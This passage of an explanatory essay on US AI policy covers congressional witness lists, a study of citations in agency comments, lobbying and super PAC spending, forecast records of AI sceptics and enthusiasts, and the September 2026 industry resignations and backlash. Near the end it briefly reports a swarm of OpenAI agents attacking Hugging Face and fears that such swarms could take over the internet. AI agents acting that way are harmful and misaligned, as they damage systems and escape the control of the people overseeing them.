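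The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution think tank, challenged the optimistic mood by complaining that the government was doing too little for AI. He pointed out that the United States had missed its goal of doubling federal funding for AI research, and he asked for support for regional AI development centres. Nobody on the panel came to argue that the technology was failing or that companies were harming people. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, sent written comments urging formal safety standards.

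Comparing this hearing with Blumenthal's does not establish that Republicans exclude critics. The two committees have different responsibilities, and Budd's chosen subject, the practical use of AI in factories and hospitals, suited industry witnesses. But a chair's choice of subject influences who will seem qualified to speak.

### Evidence in written comments

Critics can comment on a federal agency's plans without being invited. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the comments people submitted when agencies proposed rules or requested information about AI. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and selected 40 dockets (the files for each proposal or request) from ten agencies. Each docket had led to some response, such as guidance or a report.

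The agencies received 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals, and removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns. That left 2,664 substantive comments. The study therefore mostly covers organisations and provides little evidence about how agencies hear from the general public.

The researchers converted the comments into plain text and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to extract each citation and the sentence containing it. They wrote separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists, and checked the model's output against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. About 80 per cent of the links and references it extracted were correct, and it found about 80 per cent of those in the comments. Errors at this rate should not distort the comparison between groups unless the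 model did much worse with one group's comments than another's.

Tran and colleagues then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They used a statistical model to compare commenters' citation rates, adjusting for comment length and for differences between dockets and organisations. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table gives other groups' citation rates as multiples of the business rate, and "unclear" marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

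| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 (unclear) |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 (unclear) |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (unclear) | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Universities, civil society organisations and government bodies cited much more research than businesses did. Tran and colleagues say that these groups also cited more legal sources, but of the three, only civil society organisations clearly did. Trade associations exceeded businesses in legal citations by the widest margin. Companies may leave legal arguments to their trade associations, in which case their own comments understate how much evidence the industry supplies.

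These results count against one account of regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. But companies could still have a simpler advantage, since a company describing its own unreleased model may have information that no outsider has and doesn't need to cite anyone for it. Two comments with the same number of citations can also differ greatly in quality, especially since the most common sources were websites, which could be anything from a technical report to a company's blog.

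The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as the food industry has done in public health consultations. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. About 42 per cent of citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. After the same adjustments, no group relied on preprints more than another.

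Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations "honest brokers" because these groups cited many kinds of sources, which the researchers think left policymakers with more options. The evidence doesn't establish this, since the study did not record what any commenter recommended. A campaign group can cite court cases, government reports and research papers that all support the same demand. The study is better evidence that harms critics, many of whom work at universities and advocacy groups, research their claims, so a regulator would usually be wrong to dismiss their opinions as unsupported.

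### Supplying evidence and having influence

An agency can receive a well-documented comment and ignore it. Tran and colleagues could not measure the comments' influence, because many of the 40 dockets have not led to any regulation. They review research on how agencies have responded to comments in other fields, but its findings conflict.

Early studies found little sign that businesses influenced agency rules more than other commenters did. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. In a survey by Rachel Topazian and colleagues, 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Researchers have found that mass campaigns of short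 form letters have little measurable effect.

Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love explains that officials have a legal reason to acknowledge objections, because a court may later ask whether the agency considered them. Even when the text did change, the agency might have made the same change without the comment.

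If Yackee's finding applies to AI, businesses have more influence over regulators despite documenting their claims less thoroughly. That would suggest regulators reward something other than citations, such as technical detail about products, the threat of a lawsuit or the company's economic importance. However, none of these studies of agency response was about AI, and the federal government has made few binding AI rules to test the idea on.

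Research may also reach the two parties unequally. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) compared the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks cited. According to Tran and colleagues, the study's main result was that only 5 per cent of the cited papers were cited by both sides of the party divide. An AI critic who hopes that one good study will persuade everybody may find that only one party's experts mention it.

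The 5 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often each paper was cited. A paper cited in only one document cannot have citations from both sides. Suppose 90 per cent of papers were cited once and 10 per cent twice, and both parties chose papers at random in equal numbers. Half of the papers cited twice would then have one citation from each side, which is 5 per cent of the total, without any partisan bias. The parties also work on different subjects. Committees holding hearings on farming and on pollution will cite different papers even if both read widely. The figure covers science in general, and AI has divided the parties less than many other subjects.

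### Lobbying and elections

Companies pay lobbyists to meet the staff who draft bills, often long before a hearing. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, according to Transformer. The Meta and Google totals cover every subject they lobby on, not only AI. Lobbyists received almost $130 million from all clients for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

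Frontier AI companies are quickly catching up in lobbying. Their spending set a record in the second quarter of 2026, and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone had overtaken Nvidia. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, still more than its large rivals.

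Issue One (2026), which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology and AI companies in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. Few academics or advocacy groups can afford to talk to congressional staff as often as these companies can.

POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight, and AI companies have also paid for opposing campaigns in elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for safer AI, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

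Most of that money goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal election records for the two main networks. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company, opposes strict regulation. Public First, which supports tighter rules, started a few months later to counter it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that it does not spend the money on elections.

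The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for and against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in New York. He lost in June, but because there was spending on both sides, his defeat does not show how much the industry's money achieved. Other legislators may still have concluded that criticising AI companies is risky. Bores thought the campaign had an unintended effect and told Sledge that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

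The networks were more cautious afterwards. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's figures, which show that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still reported $34 million in cash. Observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

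The advertisements' messages were not always consistent. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Committees that support candidates of both parties seem to want friendly legislators more than a particular party in power.

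Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs supported lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. Candidates win and lose for many reasons, and voters may not have known who paid for the advertisements.

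According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The centre, which wants to limit election spending, argues that such sums drown out ordinary Americans' views. Its total combines donors who support opposite policies, so it is better evidence that wealthy people in the industry dominate both sides of the argument. A risk critic who agrees with Anthropic's policies has rich allies, but a harms critic who distrusts OpenAI and Anthropic equally may have none.

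### Fellowships and philanthropy

Outside groups can also pay for expertise inside the government. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology with Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a fellowship that trains mid-career conservative staff in AI policy. The foundation also helps sponsor a programme for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

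Unlike witnesses, fellows in congressional offices can explain a proposal to the member every day, decide which experts to call and suggest changes to a bill. Transformer reports complaints that the fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers them broadly useful but asks why Congress relies on private money when it could hire the same people. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, less than Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

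Philanthropy has given some risk critics far more money than a typical university department has. In 2024 Politico reported, in an article that Leach cites, that the Future of Life Institute had a $665 million cryptocurrency "war chest" in the fight over AI safety. The institute organised the letter calling for a pause. The money was a reserve, not a year's spending in Washington, so it can't be compared directly with a company's lobbying bill. Opponents have since attacked safety groups online over their funding. The money makes it harder to claim that policymakers listen to risk critics only because of their arguments.

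Lobbying is easier to measure than foundation-funded fellowships. Companies disclose their federal lobbying every quarter, while foundations report their grants once a year, often long after making them. A fellowship's influence is also hard to measure, since a fellow may disagree with whoever paid for the place. Still, technologists who join an office because they think AI is important are unlikely to tell their employer that it barely works. The fellowships may therefore unintentionally put capability sceptics at a disadvantage.

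### How much access explains

Access alone does not decide whose arguments succeed in Congress. AI companies have more lobbyists than their critics, they supplied more of Schumer's guests than anyone else, and their executives can reach the president, but the industry failed to get its moratorium on state AI rules through the Senate in 2025.

Companies have had more success at avoiding new federal laws, which is easier because a bill has to pass many stages and its opponents need to stop it at only one. Access may therefore help a company block a rule much more than it helps a critic pass one.

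Critics also gain access partly because policymakers already believe them. Chairs are more likely to invite critics they respect, so a witness list may reflect opinions the chair formed elsewhere. The loss of the Office of Technology Assessment is better evidence that access itself matters, because it changed who testified without obviously changing what legislators thought of scientists.

Unequal access probably explains who is missing from the debate better than it explains how policymakers treat the people who take part. Capability sceptics had one of the 21 seats at Blumenthal's hearings and none at Budd's. The chairs may have judged that improvements in AI had made the sceptics' arguments out of date, or their staff may not have known whom to call. Sceptics also lack the lobbyists, members and wealthy backers that help other critics get invited. The records do not show which of these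 reasons mattered.

Marcus and Altman testified on the same Senate panel in May 2023, and four months later Blumenthal named Altman, not Marcus, as a source of his proposals. This is only one remark, so it is weak evidence, and Altman may also have met senators privately. But both had the same chance to speak at the hearing, so any difference in how senators received their testimony would have to come from their arguments, their reputations or what they represented.

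## Sceptics: their forecasting record and their reception in policy

A senator who gives Marcus less weight than Altman could defend that choice by pointing to Marcus's record. It is reasonable to discount critics according to how often they have been right, and Marcus has predicted for years that language models would disappoint. If the models kept improving anyway, officials who stopped listening to him may have been learning from experience. But company executives also made predictions, and officials should judge those by the same standard.

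### Scoring the sceptics

The fairest predictions to score are those with a deadline and a result that both sides would recognise. Each is then judged right or wrong as of its deadline, whatever happened later.

At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental work, would not arrive that year, and it didn't. He also expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to be unreliable outside very narrow uses. Newport supports the second prediction in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. Programmers had good agents by then, but other workers had nothing comparable, and ChatGPT Agent once spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu.

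Marcus also predicted that nobody would release a humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. He noted that the roboticist Rodney Brooks kept making the same prediction, and both were right. Brooks's record is unusually easy to check because he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and has kept reviewing them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is his seventh review.

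Marcus's forecast about company valuations was less accurate. He predicted, with medium confidence, that 2025 could well be the year when major AI companies' valuations started to fall. Instead, OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later.

Marcus's clearest mistake was about mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had recently predicted AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy" and cited the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had warned that success at the Olympiad might not lead to progress in research.

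A year later an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that other people had verified the result by the time Buzzard woke up the next morning. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. These results show that "pure fantasy" was too strong, though Marcus could reply that a mathematician does more than solve problems.

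The prediction most often associated with Marcus is harder to score. He argued in 2022 that making language models bigger would eventually stop working, and used the phrase "hitting a wall". He gave no deadline, and he was writing about "pure scaling", which means adding data and computing power without changing the method. Companies have since added new methods, such as training models by trial and error and giving them more time to work on an answer. Marcus can claim some credit for seeing that size alone would not be enough, but a legislator who took "wall" to mean that AI would stop improving would have been badly misled.

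### Scoring the enthusiasts and the professional forecasters

Enthusiasts have often been wrong in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as missed. The table compares those four forecasts and Schmidt's with four of Marcus's.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result at the deadline |
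|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Right |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | Agents far from reliable in 2025, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Right |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | AI companies' valuations could well start to fall in 2025 | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year are "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will replace radiologists within five years | Wrong |
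| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI will write 90 per cent of code within the year | Wrong |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | Right |

Success rates calculated from this table would be misleading, because the website chose famous forecasts, which tend to be extreme. Marcus's correct forecasts were also easier to make, because most things don't change much in a year. Some forecasters also change the question before the deadline. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August, he no longer found the term useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025).

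The size of the errors matters too. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI safety, thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the risk critics Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked AI 2027, their own scenario of very fast progress. Measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, a figure they raised to about 75 per cent in July 2026. They were assessing their own predictions, but they had published numbers that anyone could check.

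The best comparison with the sceptics comes from forecasters who had no product to sell. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports their results on the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the Olympiad's gold standard by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what actually happened, and experts gave 24.6 per cent.

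By Bayes' rule, a listener who had trusted the two groups equally should give the experts' view nearly four times as much weight after the Olympiad result. But both groups had thought that result unlikely. AI researchers were no better at predicting research mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd himself saw a 7 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Officials who ignored everyone who underestimated AI would have to ignore most of the field as well as Marcus.

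Forecasters have since raised their expectations, though they remain more cautious than many company leaders. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. The same panel predicted in April and May that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person three to four hours, succeeding 80 per cent of the time. A model passed the three-hour mark before the survey closed.

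The sceptics' record on the economy is better than their record on capability. According to Todd, most forecasters expected no large effect on total output or employment by late 2026, and they were right. But superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. High revenue doesn't prove that the companies will make a profit, so it's still unclear whether Marcus's warnings of a bubble are right.

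### What a wrong forecast leaves standing

Many complaints about AI companies do not depend on how capable the technology is. If a company used an illustrator's pictures without permission, the illustrator has the same grievance whether the image generator is good or bad. A privacy complaint depends on what data the company collected and whether it had consent. But complaints about market power become more serious as products improve, because customers and rivals find it harder to do without those products.

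Some complaints depend on how well a system works. A critic who says that a hospital's diagnostic system makes too many mistakes has to drop the complaint if the system becomes reliable. More accurate facial recognition would make wrongful arrests like Robert Williams's rarer, but it would also make it easier for police to track people who have done nothing wrong. Legislators therefore need to ask whether each complaint would still apply if the system worked better.

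Critics sometimes make this harder by combining the two kinds of argument. Kagan-Kans quotes the left-wing magazine n+1 calling the word "intelligence" the AI industry's greatest feat of marketing. If a union opposes AI by arguing that it is fake, employers can easily answer the objection once the software works, even though workers have more to complain about when the software that replaces them is good.

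Companies' predictions can also distract from present complaints. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, argues that the promise of imminent AGI is skewing many debates about AI's effects on society. An official who believes that AI will soon transform medicine may see a dispute over a data centre's electricity bills as petty.

A forecaster's mistakes in one field are also weak evidence about another. The participants who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks to humanity. A senator therefore can't tell from Marcus's error about mathematics whether Marcus is right about privacy, or whether the risk critics are right about extinction.

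### The dispute over Casey Newton's essay

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton argued in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* that sceptics were taking comfort in a mistaken belief. He described two camps of critics. The first thinks AI is "fake and sucks", and consists mostly of outsiders who write on social media and in newsletters. The second thinks AI is "real and dangerous", and consists mostly of people who build or study it. Newton sided with the second camp after meeting many of its members at a conference in Berkeley.

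He offered several kinds of evidence that AI was real. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on infrastructure the following year, and people were already using AI to detect scams and to restore a patient's lost voice. He mainly complained that sceptics were "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while its builders raised the ceiling. Marcus had mocked earlier OpenAI models for failing questions that GPT-4 later answered correctly.

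Marcus told Newton that companies had trained newer models on the exact examples he had published, and that the models still failed on slight variations. He expected AI to improve, but thought generative AI would probably do so only if companies added something beyond more data and computing power. In a longer reply, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus conceded that some of Newton's essay was "dead-on" but considered it among the worst Newton had written.

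Other sceptics rejected the division into camps. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, explained that a technology can do harm by working as intended, with bad effects on a large scale, or by failing to work and spreading anyway. His example of the second was ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that police use to locate gunfire. American cities bought it relying on the company's marketing, and an audit in New York later found that it wasted officers' time. A critic may therefore think a product more dangerous because they doubt that it works, particularly when governments buy it.

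Karpf also thought journalists were too forgiving of mistakes by people who build things. Musk has promised fully self-driving cars for more than a decade, and Karpf expected that if they ever arrive, only sceptics will complain about the delay. He judges a wrong prediction more strictly when there is more power behind it. A billionaire's forecast can attract investment or stop a public project, and nobody gets the money back if the forecast fails. This rule suits policymakers, since a bad forecast from Altman can do more damage than one from Marcus. But it concerns the harm an error does, so an official who wants to know who is likely to be right next time still has to look at each forecaster's record.

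Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, was angrier. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, he complained that technology journalists exclude critics until the harm is too obvious to ignore. He pointed out that Newton had said he regretted keeping an open mind about cryptocurrency, which the sceptics had been right about. Marx also argued that belief in superintelligence leads to regulation that favours the industry, and that AI moves authority from individuals to large organisations, however clever the software is.

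Newton has turned out to be right about the direction of the technology. Karpf counted it in Marcus's favour that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5 and was promoting a model built on a different approach, but that approach led to much of the later progress. Newton's two camps still described the critics poorly. Willison (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, highlighted a reply by Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine groups of sceptics. Bender's objections to working conditions and Marx's to corporate power don't fit either camp. An official who learned about the debate from Newton's essay could easily conclude that only insiders had serious concerns.

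### What happens to doubt in policy meetings

Salvaggio describes a similar sorting in policy discussions, where people who question AI's abilities first apologise for sounding like sceptics. He attributes this partly to the pressure on officials' time, which leads them to rely on shorthand. Over the years, people who think AGI is inevitable have supplied most of that shorthand. In these meetings everyone can support "safety" and "responsibility", while a remark about corporate power sounds political. He also thinks warnings of extinction persuade lawmakers because science fiction has prepared them for the idea.

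In Salvaggio's experience, people can privately disbelieve in AGI and still be taken seriously, but those who insist that everyone acknowledge its implausibility come across as unhelpful. If so, sceptics lose influence by raising a question that the others have agreed to leave aside. This exclusion is milder than refusing to invite them, and it would not show up in witness lists.

His own essay also shows why some of that resistance might have been reasonable. In October 2025 he called the evidence of progress towards AGI "flimsy" and suggested that many improvements were tricks of presentation, although AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. An official could have found this argument unconvincing without being prejudiced against him.

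### Where officials listened

In Senate testimony in May 2023, Marcus cited his doubts about AI as a reason to regulate it. He told senators that current systems were unreliable, could produce convincing falsehoods and were spreading faster than anyone could check them. He proposed a safety review like the one for new medicines before companies released a system widely, an agency to monitor products afterwards, and access for independent scientists.

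Marcus also influenced the questioning. When a senator asked about jobs, Altman, who was on the same panel, gave a hopeful answer. Marcus remarked that Altman had never told the committee his worst fear, and Blumenthal asked Altman to respond. Altman then said he feared the industry could cause significant harm to the world. Few critics get such an answer from a chief executive in public, although no law followed.

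A sceptical argument had a more concrete success in the dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Some risk critics wanted the government to restrict these models. In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, proposed judging them by their marginal risk. This is the harm people can do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models or existing tools such as search engines.

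Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that existing research was not good enough to establish how much open models add to the risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. This added risk is called marginal risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a particular attack with a search engine and an 11 per cent chance with an open model. The model's marginal risk is 1 percentage point, but a study that tested only the model would report 11 per cent and make it look far more dangerous.

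President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the resulting report in July 2024. The report weighed the evidence by marginal risk and cited the researchers' work. It advised the government to keep monitoring open models but not to restrict them yet.

In this case, officials adopted a method from critics of the industry's more dramatic claims, under a president whose party was generally more willing to regulate. The researchers' reputation mattered less because they supplied a test that officials could apply themselves. Meta and many start-ups also opposed restrictions, for commercial reasons, and other academics wanted open models for research. Nobody can tell how much the paper added to that pressure.

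The argument also gets weaker as AI improves. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that OpenAI justified releasing open-weight models in August 2025 partly by saying that they added little to the biological risk from existing open models. If each company compares its model with the last one released, every step can look small while the total risk becomes large. Officials who use marginal risk need to measure it from a fixed starting point, such as what a criminal could do before any of these models existed.

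### White House advisers and slow progress

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it in full.

Sacks said doomers had predicted that one leading model would improve itself until it left all others behind. He replied that the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. He thought forecasts of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself" because AI still needed people to give it goals, supply background and check its work. His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, writing that the idea of imminent AGI was "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

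The original post is more careful than some accounts suggest. Sacks praised the strong improvement in AI models and admitted that the situation could change. He mentioned neither safety testing nor export controls. He came closest to discussing regulation when he warned that the state and a dominant company might together turn "Trust & Safety" into censorship. He was discrediting the people who wanted safety rules, but he did not say that slower progress made the rules unnecessary.

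His evidence could not support such a broad conclusion. Competition between equally good models counts against the idea of a single runaway leader. But AI 2027, the best-known scenario of that kind, placed the runaway phase in 2027, so nothing that happened in August 2025 could have refuted it. Progress had not stopped either. Obsolete cites estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that GPT-4 failed half the time on programming tasks that take a person five minutes, while GPT-5 reached that failure rate on tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes.

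The idea that AI had stalled still spread quickly in Washington. Dave Kasten, who campaigns for AI safety, said that many people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Press coverage helped spread the idea. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, as saying it made sense for people to focus on AI's applications rather than on AGI. The newspaper left out his next sentence, in which he said that progress was still very rapid, and added it only after he complained.

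Obsolete suggests that this story had consequences, because President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China shortly after Sacks's post. But Nvidia had already announced in July that the government would grant the licences, which weakens that evidence. In *GPT-5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, was alarmed by Sacks's argument but thought it changed nothing, because the administration had already chosen to maximise sales of American chips and models and GPT-5's reception was only its latest talking point.

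If Mowshowitz is right, Sacks was using sceptical arguments selectively, and a comparison with Marcus supports this. In January 2025 Marcus, who thought AI needed a dedicated regulator, had also predicted that American and Chinese companies would converge on broadly similar models. Sacks made much the same observation about American companies but treated it as good news that called for no new rules. He quoted Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, and did not credit Marcus or any other academic sceptic.

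Sacks's later conduct is better evidence of why he dismissed the risk critics. If slow progress had been his main reason, the breakthroughs of 2026 should have made him more receptive, but he attributed the new warnings to a well-funded political campaign. He may have had other reasons all along, such as competition with China. The administration as a whole was less consistent, since it ordered a voluntary review of new models in 2026.

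### Taking AI seriously without expecting a sudden transformation

Kapoor and Narayanan offer officials a way to doubt the industry's forecasts without assuming that the technology will fail. Journalists have often called them sceptics, partly because they published a book and a newsletter called AI Snake Oil, although they expect large benefits from AI. They set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent beings that people had to control. Sacks made similar-sounding claims a few months later but did not cite Kapoor and Narayanan.

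In November 2026, with Bommasani, they explained more directly how they differ from both sides. Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether a person takes AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to using it seriously. Many AI executives accept the potential and disregard the obstacles. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down because they think a sufficiently powerful system would overcome any other obstacle. Other people see the obstacles clearly but want to keep existing institutions as they are.

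Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast may predict that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and an opponent may reply that clinical trials take years. They agree that trials take years, but want to know whether testing can become faster without becoming less safe. They favour similar reforms elsewhere and want society to become more resilient to harmful uses of AI that nobody manages to prevent.

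This position has held up better than Marcus's through the breakthroughs of 2026, because it depends on how quickly people and organisations change. The effects on employment and total output have been small so far, which is consistent with this position but also with what an enthusiast would expect just before a sudden transformation.

Kapoor and colleagues have also made a claim about capability that could prove wrong. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

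## Warnings from inside the companies and the backlash of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he was resigning. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. Officials could not dismiss him, as they can an outside critic, by saying he didn't know what the companies were building. Within a week, several senators, the heads of the best-known AI companies and the president had joined the argument.

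### The first nine days

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's argument was more specific than this. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone, and he said he was leaving the industry altogether.

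Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Johnston put the total at 173 million views by 25 September, though one person can account for several views. Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him, including Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Hubinger also defended the company, which he believed was "trying its best". On 12 September, the conservative site RedState reported another resignation in *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits* (Becker, 2026).

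The day after Coxon's announcement, Senator Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was already negotiating a milder bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Gold reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). The next day, Gold described a dispute over how far the bill should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

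On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. His two main reasons, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), were that AI was becoming able to build the next generation of AI and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei worried that in six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman supported him that weekend and asked the government to help with international coordination.

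President Trump replied on Monday 14 September. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to Basu, Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and called it a hoax, as he had previously called climate change and his own impeachments.

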